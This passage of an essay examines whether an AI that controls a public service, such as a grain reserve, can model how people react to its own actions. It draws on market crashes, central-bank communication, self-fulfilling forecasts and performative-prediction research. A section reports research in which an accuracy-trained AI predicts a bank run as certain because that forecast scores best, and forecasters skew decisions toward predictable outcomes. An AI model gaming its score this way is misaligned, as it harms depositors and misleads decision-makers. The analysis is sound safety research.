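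LTCM failed partly because it had borrowed heavily, since a fund without debts could have waited for prices to converge. The Russian default triggered the crisis in August, when many traders are on holiday and markets are thin. But neither the borrowing nor the default explains why so many distant markets moved against LTCM together. Bad luck is not a convincing explanation either, because by one account of the fund's risk model, losses as large as August's were unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. It is far more likely that the model was wrong about how markets could move together, and the fund's imitators may explain why. When the essay appeared, however, the evidence about their role was still largely anecdotal.

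On 2 September, Meriwether sent investors a private letter asking for more capital, and it appeared on the internet almost immediately. Traders then refused to buy anything they thought LTCM owned, because they expected the fund to dump its holdings soon. The banks that had traded with LTCM calculated the collateral it owed them using prices that favoured themselves. They did this to protect themselves against the fund's failure, but it drained the fund's remaining capital and made failure unavoidable without a rescue.

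### One powerful actor

Most of the damage in October 1987 and August 1998 came from many firms following similar rules, so both cases are imperfect guides to a single AI that runs a grain reserve. An insurer in 1987 knew its own orders but had to guess how much the others would sell. The operators of the grain AI know how much it plans to buy, so they can at least include the direct effect of its trades in the model.

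Even one very large seller's effect on prices is hard to isolate. Financial History (2018) describes how Wells Fargo, managing money for General Motors' fund, sold almost $1.1 billion of shares in 13 batches on 19 October 1987. The orders stopped at about 2 p.m., and the Dow recovered for a while. But other traders also cut back their selling around then, because the exchange's order system was running late.

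LTCM's last weeks are closer to the case of a powerful AI. People reacted to what they expected one named fund to do next, and their reactions hurt it before it had sold much of what they feared it would sell. Grain traders could react similarly to a rumour that the AI was about to release its reserve.

The banking crisis of 2007–08 is another example of people reacting to a few powerful institutions. Rating agencies let banks download the software the agencies used to rate the safety of bundles of loans. Banks used it to search for the most profitable bundle that would still get a high rating, which was usually the riskiest one. Subprime mortgage securities later defaulted at around a hundred times the rate assumed in Standard & Poor's 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the model's assumptions had been reasonable given past experience, and that they failed because banks exploited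 them. The fall in American house prices also contributed to the hundredfold error.

AI could also recreate the crowded trades of 1987 and 1998. If hundreds of funds used trading systems built on the same AI model, the same news might lead them all to sell at once, even though no fund had copied another. Each fund could have tested its system carefully, but on prices from before the others adopted the model. The company that supplied the model might be the only one able to know how many funds were using it.

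A powerful institution can sometimes choose a model with these effects in mind. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees every option traded on US exchanges and requires deposits to cover possible losses. It realized that if it used a model in which extreme price moves are very rare, one such move would sharply raise the model's estimate of risk. The corporation would then suddenly demand much larger deposits from firms already in trouble, which could make prices even more volatile. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the corporation therefore switched to a model in which extreme moves are fairly common. A single shock changes that model's estimates much less, so required deposits stay steadier in a crisis.

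## What have central banks learned from acting on models in public?

A central bank is probably the closest existing case to an AI that runs a public service using a social model. Like such an AI, it is one large actor, whereas the trouble in 1987 and 1998 came from many firms acting alike. Its staff model how households, firms and investors behave, and investors pay economists to model the bank.

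A central bank directly controls very little. Its main tool is an overnight interest rate, but mortgages and company loans depend on longer-term rates, which depend largely on what investors expect the overnight rate to be in future. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) recount how Ben Bernanke compared the economy to a car whose speed depends on how hard people expect the driver to press the accelerator over the rest of the trip. Bernanke later chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), and in 2015 he called monetary policy "98 percent talk and only two percent action", a line that Angeletos and Sastry (2019) quote in *Managing Expectations*. A central bank's policy therefore works mainly through people's knowledge of it.

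### From secrecy to published forecasts

Central banks used to say almost nothing. Early in Alan Greenspan's time as chair, which began in 1987, the Fed did not announce changes to its interest rate target, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed*. It issued its first statement on 4 February 1994, to announce its first rate rise in five years. The news surprised investors, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4 per cent that day (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

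Other central banks had already gone further. New Zealand adopted a public inflation target around 1990, and Canada, Britain and Sweden soon followed. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, the economist Woodford describes how several of these banks came to publish economic projections based on how they intended to set interest rates, and to use those projections to justify their decisions. In August 2003, the Fed began using its statements to give *forward guidance*, which means telling the public about future policy. Since 2012 it has also published a "dot plot" showing where each policymaker thinks interest rates should go.

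Announced targets seem to have changed what people expect. Morris and Shin review studies of inflation forecasts for six to ten years ahead. In five countries with formal targets, the forecasts no longer moved with recent inflation, but in the United States and the euro area they still did. The effect of targets on expectations is a helpful kind of performativity, because if firms and unions expect the 2 per cent inflation the bank has promised, they set prices and wages to match, which makes the promise easier to keep.

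Investors also react to whatever they think the bank is watching. In October 1979 the Fed began to base its policy on the growth of the money supply, which it already reported weekly. Over the next three years, the typical change in three-month Treasury bill yields in the 90 minutes around each release was about 0.23 percentage points, up from 0.04 before. Some of the increase came from the Fed's decision to let interest rates move more freely, but investors were also using the figures to predict what the Fed would do next.

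### A pledge in 2012 and a hint in 2013

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. They demanded a yield, or annual return, of more than 7.5 per cent to hold ten-year Spanish government bonds. The fear was partly self-fulfilling, since high borrowing costs made default more likely.

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB offered to buy the shorter-term bonds of troubled countries, with no limit set in advance, if their governments accepted conditions. The economists Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza later estimated that these announcements lowered two-year yields in Spain and Italy by about 2 percentage points and left German and French yields unchanged. The ECB bought no bonds under the scheme, so a model that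 took only its purchases as input would have predicted no effect.

The ECB's pledge worked because investors believed it, and they had good reason to, since the bank can create as many euros as it likes. An AI that runs a grain reserve cannot create grain, so a similar promise from it would be credible only up to the size of its stock.

The following year the Fed moved markets more than it meant to. It was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. On 22 May 2013 Bernanke told Congress that the Fed might slow these purchases at one of its next few meetings if the economy kept improving. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.9 per cent to about 3 per cent by early September, and the currencies of India, Brazil and several other countries fell sharply. The Fed did not reduce its purchases until January 2014, and then by only $10 billion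 a month.

Better economic news probably explains some of the rise in yields. But investors in this "taper tantrum" also inferred that the Fed would raise its overnight rate sooner, although Bernanke insisted that this decision was separate from slowing bond purchases. To forecast such an episode, a social model would have to predict how people interpret a remark.

Economists' models of expectations overstate the effects of even simple promises. In a standard model, a promise to cut interest rates for one quarter five years from now raises spending today as much as an immediate cut of the same size. It raises inflation more than the immediate cut does, because firms setting prices look ahead to five years of higher spending. Real promises about the distant future have far weaker effects, a mismatch that economists call the *forward guidance puzzle*.

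One explanation is that the model assumes everyone hears the promise, knows that everyone else has heard it, and works out what they will all do. Angeletos and Sastry study people who doubt that others are paying attention. A household that expects others to increase their spending only slightly also expects little extra income, so it spends less than it otherwise would and the promise has less effect. They find that when this feedback is strong, the bank does better to promise an outcome, such as a level of unemployment, than an interest rate. Adding people's knowledge of the policy to a social model may therefore not fix it, because a model with perfectly rational people can overstate their reactions as badly as the old models understated them.

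### When the forecasts lose their information

Central banks also use markets and surveys to learn what private forecasters expect, because those forecasters may know things that the bank does not, such as what wages thousands of firms are about to agree. Bernanke and Woodford (1997) showed in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* that a policy of raising interest rates whenever private forecasts of inflation go above the target can defeat itself. If the bank tries to keep the forecasts exactly on target, there is typically no equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that would be right given how the bank responds to them.

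A much simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose inflation will be 3 points above target if the bank does nothing, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by one point. Forecasters know all this, but the bank sees only their forecasts. If they expect the bank to bring inflation back to target, they forecast inflation on target. The bank then sees no reason to act, inflation ends up 3 points too high, and the forecasts are wrong. If they instead forecast inflation 3 points above target, the bank raises rates by 3 points, inflation returns to target, and the forecasts are wrong again.

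The bank can avoid the contradiction with a milder rule, raising rates by k points for each point by which the forecasts exceed the target. The forecasts are then right if they show an excess of 3/(1 + k) points. This excess shrinks as the bank responds more strongly, so the forecasts reveal less. The last column below gives the error in the interest rate if the bank's survey misreports the forecasts by 0.1 points without the forecasters knowing.

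| Response k | Forecast excess inflation | Rise in interest rate | Error in rate from a 0.1-point survey error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1 point | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 9 | 0.3 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 29 | 0.1 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

With the strongest response, a survey that reads 0.1 points too low would show no excess, so the bank would leave interest rates alone and inflation would be 3 points above target.

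Bernanke and Woodford also found that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria, so the same rule can lead to different outcomes depending on what people expect. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model of the economy. The bank then faces the problem Lucas raised, because such a model has to describe how people's decisions depend on policy.

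The grain AI could have the same problem. Suppose it watches grain prices for signs of a coming shortage, and traders expect it to release grain whenever one threatens. Because traders trust the reserve, prices might stay stable even if the harvest is failing. If the AI took the stable prices as evidence of plentiful grain, it might release too little.

### Can a public forecast crowd out private judgement?

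Publishing a forecast can also change how much weight people give their own information. Morris and Shin (2002) gave a simple model of this in *Social Value of Public Information*. Each person wants to choose an action that fits the true state of the economy but also matches what others do, like a trader who plans to resell soon. Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has a private estimate.

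Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to matching others. In equilibrium they put a weight of α/(α + (1 − r)β) on the public forecast. If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0.75, that weight is 80 per cent, although 50 per cent would give the most accurate estimate. People give the public forecast extra weight because it also helps them predict one another, so any mistake in it affects everyone.

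A poor public forecast can therefore be worse than none. With r at 0.75 and the variance of private errors set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Public forecast | Average squared error of people's actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Eight times the variance of a private estimate | 1.33 |
| Twice the variance | 1.00 |
| The same variance | 0.68 |

*The Economist* reported the result under the headline "It's not always good to talk". But Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that openness is usually beneficial in the same model. Making the public forecast more precise does harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a private estimate, and only if people care more about matching others than about being right. The Fed's forecasts have been more accurate than private ones, so a central bank is very unlikely to meet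 these conditions. Svensson's argument is convincing within this model. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong called the comment an important contribution that opened a debate about the size of the effect.

The model leaves out a central bank's direct policy actions. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) adds them, which makes the case against disclosure considerably stronger. A bank that can act on its information presumably has less to gain from publishing it. The same would be true of an AI that controls a grain reserve.

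Svensson's reply also does not address a different worry, which Morris and Shin developed in their 2005 paper. A central bank learns about the economy by watching what people do. If people base their decisions on the bank's forecast, the bank learns less from their behaviour and begins to see "merely its own reflection". In their equations, with r at 0.85, private errors of variance 1 and a fairly clear view of what people do, the error variance of the bank's own estimate is about 1.1 if it does not publish and 2.0 if it does. A bank that started to publish but kept its old forecasting method would also make worse forecasts than it needed to, which they describe as a variation of the Lucas critique. They admitted that their argument was speculative, because the loss of information is hard to observe.

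*Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) gives some evidence of the crowding out that Morris and Shin feared. It analysed more than 300,000 reports by 26 teams of professional forecasters over 26 years. On average, a quarter of their research was about the Fed, and the share rose from 20 to 40 per cent as a Fed meeting approached. Forecasters who gave the Fed about 15 percentage points more of their attention made errors that were 0.02 percentage points smaller for its interest rate, but 0.05 points larger for economic growth and 0.14 points larger for inflation. These effects are small, and forecasters who study the Fed closely may differ in other ways.

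Hubert (2013) found in *FOMC Forecasts as a Focal Point for Private Expectations* that private forecasts of current-year inflation moved closer together when the Fed published its own. The forecasters may have learned something or may have copied the Fed, and a central bank that saw only the agreement could not tell which.

### What the recent reviews changed

Central banks have lately become more cautious about announcing a single expected path. The ECB kept its 2 per cent inflation target in its June 2025 review but put more weight on scenarios and on the risks around its main forecast. In 2024 Bernanke reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England and recommended that it publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which show a forecast as bands that widen over time. The Bank has since used scenarios more, and in November 2025 it began to publish each policymaker's reasoning. Unlike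 a single forecast, scenarios let people see how the bank would respond if events turned out differently. They may also discourage people from relying too heavily on one number.

The Fed's August 2025 review kept the 2 per cent inflation target but dropped the 2020 strategy of letting inflation run above 2 per cent for a while after a period below it. That strategy could help only if people understood it and changed their expectations. Policymakers discussed their communications but kept the dot plot of their interest-rate projections.

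Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, has gone much further. At his first meeting, in June, the Fed cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and removed guidance about its next moves, Rugaber reports. Warsh also declined to contribute to the dot plot. Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that Warsh has long argued that guidance ties policymakers to a path even when the data change. He also expects saying less to turn investors' attention from the Fed to the economy. Milo's results give some support to this expectation.

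The yield on two-year government bonds rose from 4.05 per cent before the meeting to 4.16 per cent the day after. The reduced guidance may not have caused the rise, because half of the 18 policymakers who submitted projections expected to raise rates that year. One market strategist told Rugaber that less guidance might leave mortgage rates about a quarter of a percentage point higher than they would otherwise be.

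Economists disagree about how much a central bank should explain. In Kotok's *The Fed* (2026), the economist Martin Barnes supports Warsh and opposes naming the exact levels of inflation or unemployment that would trigger a change, since other factors always matter. Barnes thinks the Fed can easily correct investors who misjudge its intentions by issuing a statement, though the taper tantrum suggests this is harder than he expects. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, argues in American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* that the public and legislators need to know how the Fed might react to new data. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and two others lead a task force that is due to propose changes around the end of 2026.

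### Where the comparison breaks down

A central bank's policy is fairly easy to follow. It has a few instruments, mainly an interest rate and a stock of bonds, and the Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year. Investors have weeks to study each decision, and the bank has weeks to watch their response. An AI that managed food supply might adjust thousands of prices and orders every hour. People would find its policy much harder to learn, and might react to a mistaken idea of it.

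Central banks also answer to legislatures, which can question their leaders and change their legal duties. When Bernanke's remark unsettled investors in 2013, Congress and journalists could ask him what it meant. An AI's operators could answer such questions for it only if they understood its policy well enough to explain it.

Most importantly, central banks do not claim to have proved anything. In 2005 Britain's statisticians cut their estimate of growth early that year so far that it fell at the outer edge of the range in the Bank of England's May forecast. In August the Bank published a new chart with a much wider range for the near future and continued to set policy. If an AI's permission to act had depended on a proof based on the May chart, its operators would have needed a new model and a new proof, and the AI would already have been acting for three months on a forecast whose range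 was too narrow.

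## Can a model that includes the AI and people's reactions be consistent?

The most direct reply to the Lucas critique is to include the AI's policy and people's reactions to it in the world model, which makes it a *closed-loop model*. This seems circular, because the best policy depends on how people will react, and their reactions depend on the policy. Modellers can deal with this by looking for a *fixed point*, which is a forecast or policy that is still right after people have reacted to it. A fixed point may not exist, and there was none for the strictest interest-rate rule that Bernanke and Woodford studied.

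### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast changes what people do. If the forecaster corrects for this, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A pollster announces 60 per cent, some supporters decide they don't need to vote, and the candidate gets only 54. If the pollster had announced 54, more supporters would have voted and the candidate would have got 57. But if each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by half a point, a forecast of 56 per cent will be exactly right.

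In 1954 two papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, proved that under broad conditions there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the proofs assume that the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, and that both stay within fixed limits.

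A graph shows why this is enough. The forecast runs along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the result equals the forecast. A curve shows the result that each forecast would produce. It starts on or above the diagonal, because when the forecast is 0 the result cannot be lower, and it ends on or below the diagonal, because when the forecast is 100 the result cannot be higher. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

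The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster could reach a correct forecast by correcting one failed forecast after another. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. If each extra point in the forecast lost the candidate 1.5 points, a pollster who replaced each forecast with the latest result could go from 60 to 50 to 65 to 42.5, moving further from a correct forecast each time. A forecast of 56 would still come true, and a pollster who knew how the forecast affected the vote could calculate it without publishing any of the others.

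The curve is hard to know because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster needs to know every equation that governs people's behaviour, including how far they will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the economy is uncertain, even an otherwise well-behaved one may allow no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecast draws on only a very narrow class of data.

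### Refitting the model after people react

Modellers who do not know the curve can deploy a model, watch how people react, fit a new model to the new data, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which this succeeds. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data after people have reacted to that model. In ordinary machine learning, D does not depend on θ.

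A model is *performatively stable* if no other model better fits the data that its use produces. Modellers who refit a stable model to that data get the same model back, so stable models are the fixed points of refitting. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

These can be different models, as a lending version of one of their examples shows. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers would repay if the bank forecast a 50 per cent repayment rate. Borrowers with better forecasts get cheaper loans, so each 10-point rise in the forecast raises repayment by 2 points. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because 75 per cent then repay. If the bank forecasts 83 per cent, only 77 per cent repay, but the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The error falls because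 the exaggerated forecast makes repayment more certain and therefore easier to predict.

Stability is easier for an auditor to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to its own data. To check whether it is optimal, they would have to know how people would react to every other model.

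Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a stable model if ρ = εβ/γ is less than 1. ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β is how strongly a shift in the data affects the fitting, and γ is how sharply the error grows away from the best fit. For a forecast fitted by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that changing the forecast by one unit changes the outcome by less than one unit. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ.

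### The grain reserve with traders' reactions included

In the grain-reserve example, traders hold R(g) = 20 − g/3 units when the public reserve is g, and the country needs a total of 50 to keep the yearly risk of shortage at 1 per cent. Suppose the modellers leave R out of the model but measure the traders' stock each year. The AI then picks the smallest reserve that would bring the total to 50 if that stock stayed the same.

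The table shows what happens, assuming that the risk falls by a constant proportion for each extra unit between totals of 40 and 50.

| Year | Traders' stock in the model | Public reserve | Traders' actual stock | Total | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 6.7 | 46.7 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 43.3 | 5.6 | 48.9 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 44.4 | 5.2 | 49.6 | 1.05% |
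| Limit | 5 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 1% |

Refitting converges because each extra unit of public grain raises the next year's reserve by only a third of a unit. At 45 units the model matches the traders' behaviour, and the specification holds again. But the risk exceeds the limit in every earlier year, even though the verifier produces a valid proof each time. The chance of at least one shortage in the first four years is about 7.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent if the risk had been 1 per cent each year.

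Starting with too high a reserve would have avoided this. If the first reserve were 60 units, traders would hold nothing, and refitting would lower the reserve to 50, then 46.7, then 45.6. The total would never drop below 50.

A closed-loop model gives the answer in one step. The modellers put R into the world model, and the verifier finds the smallest g for which g + 20 − g/3 is at least 50, which is 45. The government must store 15 more units than in the first proposal because a third of whatever it stores replaces private grain.

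This all depends on R being correct. If traders actually cut their holdings by half a unit for each unit in the public reserve, they would hold nothing once the reserve passed 40. With a reserve of 45, the total would then also be 45 and the risk would be 2 per cent. The next section discusses whether anyone can estimate R beforehand.

### Reactions that jump

When people's reactions jump, there may be no stable model. For example, a navigation app might forecast the chance of a jam on a side road. If the forecast is 50 per cent or less, everyone takes the road and it jams, but if it is higher, everyone stays away and the road is clear. On the graph, the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50 without touching it. An app that refits to the latest day's traffic will alternate forever between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent, and every forecast will be wrong.

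Jumps are common where people act on a threshold. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. Even without jumps, strong reactions can make a stable model hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that when ρ is well above 1, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

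Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the modeller choose at random among several models. They prove that if a modeller runs any *no-regret* learning method, meaning one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then picks at random from the models it produced, the resulting mixture is close to stable. The theorem holds for any reaction pattern, including ones with jumps, and also when people react to the whole history of models as well as the current one.

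This is a weaker kind of stability, in which the mixture's average error is almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data. The navigation app could achieve this by forecasting a 50 per cent chance of a jam on half of all days, chosen at random, and 51 per cent on the others. The road would jam on half the days, and no constant forecast would have fitted that record much better. Yet both forecasts would be badly wrong, because the road would always jam after a forecast of 50 per cent and never after a forecast of 51.

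A safety proof usually needs more than models that are accurate on average. If a government drew its grain policy at random from a stable mixture of policies, the models could match the traders' behaviour on average over many draws and still be wrong about how traders would respond to this year's policy.

Deploying each new model is also an experiment on the public, so the number of deployments matters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that needs roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted excess error. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. With 10 parameters and an ε of 0.001, the method needs about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The general guarantee in the same authors' other paper would require about a million.

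If ρ is at most 1, the modeller can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. Seventy deployments would take a little over a year for a social media company that updates its model every week, and 70 years for a government that changes its grain policy once a year.

### Consistent forecasts can be bad ones

A forecast that comes true may still be useless or harmful. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studied forecasts that affect outcomes but not the characteristics of the people concerned. He proved that modellers can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to produce, on average and within many subgroups, although the modellers may need to randomize. But he also proved that such forecasts can have the largest error of any the modeller could have chosen.

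Suppose a company will survive if analysts rate its chances above 50 per cent and fail if they rate its chances below 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, it is equally likely to survive or fail. A forecast of 50 per cent is consistent but gives no useful information. A forecast of 100 per cent is also consistent, and it is always right and saves the company.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more worrying example. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is p, the actual probability is

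f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The newspaper could publish any of them and be right.

The first forecast determines which fixed point repeated revision reaches. The slope of f is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point and 0.64 at the highest, so small errors shrink there. The slope is 1.225 at the middle fixed point, 60 per cent, so small errors grow. A first forecast of 55 per cent produces a 53.8 per cent chance of a run, and further revisions lower the forecast towards 10 per cent, where the bank will probably survive. A first forecast of 65 per cent produces a 66 per cent chance, and further revisions raise the forecast towards 90 per cent, where the bank will probably not survive.

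Bank runs allow several consistent forecasts because depositors follow one another. Palacio-Vera contrasts people who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a run, with people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding traffic. If people do the opposite and react smoothly, the curve on the graph slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal only once, but if they follow one another it slopes upwards and may cross several times. A verifier that checks a closed-loop model of the bank therefore has to find every crossing, or fixed point. If the specification allows a 20 per cent chance of a run, the lowest fixed point passes and the other two fail.

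### Does rewarding accuracy produce honest forecasts?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an AI trained to be accurate would generally not report a fixed point. They study *strictly proper scoring rules*, which make honesty a forecaster's only best strategy as long as forecasts do not affect outcomes. When they do, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

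Their bank-run formula gives a striking illustration when the score is the squared error, where lower is better.

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain earns the best possible score. That forecast is wrong by more than 5 points, but it scores well because it makes the run nearly certain. An AI that chose forecasts only for their expected score would therefore make this announcement and ruin the bank.

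Designers can change the scoring rule to discourage this. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct scoring rules that make the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

Another remedy is to train the AI as if its forecasts had no effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this training produces fixed-point forecasts. Prediction markets, where many traders bet on the outcome, also produce fixed points or forecasts close to them. Neither remedy determines which fixed point results, so the newspaper could still publish 90 per cent.

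The newspaper could also ask for forecasts that are conditional on a decision, such as "if the government does this, the chance of success is that", which Hudson (2024) considers in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Because such a forecast already states what people will do in response to it, it no longer changes its own outcome. But the forecaster can now distort the decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The second option's result is easier to predict, because it fails 75 per cent of the time, so a forecaster scored on accuracy does better by understating the first option's chance of success until the decision-maker picks the second.

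Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable option, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for public reactions to a new AI, because the forecasters might all misjudge them in the same way.

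### Choosing among forecasts that would come true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds these ideas into a design called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates probabilities from a fixed dataset and has no goals of its own. Ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, selects which predictions to release.

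The design treats publishing a prediction as an action with consequences. The scaffold can ask the predictor how likely a bank run is if the system publishes a forecast of 10 per cent, or 20, or any other number q. It then looks for a q that the predictor would still endorse, given that q is what the public will hear. In the paper's notation, this requires

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the event, x is the background information, and the do(...) term means that the system publishes q.

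If several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the bank, it would publish 10 per cent. If none does, the scaffold can publish the value that comes closest. This would not help much on the side road, where the closest forecast is 50 per cent and publishing it makes a jam certain. The scaffold can also withhold a prediction if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too far.

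During training, the predictor never learns from the effects of its own forecasts. If a forecast causes a bank run, that event may enter the dataset for a later version, but only as one more fact to explain. Training therefore does not directly reward forecasts that make the world predictable. Bengio and colleagues admit that dangerous predictors could still arise by accident, and their safety theorem assumes that training does not make them much more common than they were at the start of training.

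Unlike simple refitting, the approach requires someone to state openly why the system published 10 per cent when 90 per cent would also have come true. Choosing between two self-fulfilling forecasts is a policy decision, and it is better to make it in writing than to let training settle it by accident.

It still depends on the predictor forecasting people's reactions correctly. The paper requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also governed some past event, but few past events may resemble the arrival of a powerful AI. Its guarantees are relative to what the data support, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. The predictor could learn from these that forecasts have effects,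 but probably not how a nation's grain traders would behave.

The rule for withholding predictions also depends on silence being the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries risk need separate analysis. The grain reserve is such a case, since the yearly risk of shortage is over 10 per cent without any public grain.

### Checking every equilibrium

The closed-loop models so far need a forecast of what people will do. Computer scientists have developed *rational verification*, which starts instead from what people want. The modeller lists the players in a game, the moves open to them and each player's goal. The verifier then checks whether a property holds in the game's *Nash equilibria*, the sets of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

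*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that does this. Users state the goals and the property in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about time such as "the reserve never runs out". EVE can check whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every one. The difference is crucial for safety. In a game version of the bank run, depositors might stay calm in one equilibrium and panic in another, so "the bank survives" would hold in some equilibrium but not in every one.

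Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, study a version that fits a controlling AI well. One player, the Leader, follows a fixed strategy, and the verifier checks whether the Leader's goal is met for every rational response by the others. They argue that it may be easier to identify people's high-level objectives than to model their behaviour. They also consider a stricter definition of rationality, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out. For example, it would exclude a threat by traders to destroy their own grain if the government builds a reserve, because they would lose money by doing it.

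If the Leader's strategy leaves the others with no rational response, the check passes automatically, because there are no rational responses to violate the property. A verifier that used this definition would approve Bernanke and Woodford's strictest rule for any property. Brice and colleagues therefore propose a stronger test, which checks the property against responses that are as close to rational as the game allows.

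Computation is another obstacle. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that when players care about their long-run average payoff, deciding whether at least one equilibrium satisfies a temporal-logic property is PSPACE-complete. In practice, the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The problem is harder in games about storage. In what Brice and colleagues call energy games, each player must keep a stock of something, such as fuel or money, from falling below zero. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether every equilibrium of such a game is safe. A program that checks Nash equilibria will eventually find an unsafe one if it exists, but it may run for ever if there is none. A modeller of the grain reserve could avoid this result by capping the stocks and the number of years, though the number of cases to check would still grow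 quickly.

Equilibrium checks also leave out the time people take to reach equilibrium. In the grain example, the equilibrium risk of shortage with a public reserve of 45 units is 1 per cent. If the traders overreacted in the first year and kept only 2 units, the total reserve would be 47 units and that year's risk would be about 1.5 per cent.

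## Can people's reactions be estimated before the AI acts?

A closed-loop model needs a response function, but nobody has data on how people react to a system that has never run. Economists would call this an identification problem. Data *identify* a quantity if enough of them would determine its value. In the grain-reserve example, the government held no grain before the AI began to act, so every past year gives the same point on the traders' response function, a private stock of 20 when the public reserve g is 0. A modeler could use a century of such records to estimate that point very precisely, but not to estimate how fast traders cut their stocks as g grows.

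| Possible response function | Traders' stock if the reserve is 30 | Reserve needed for a total of 50 |
|---|---|---|
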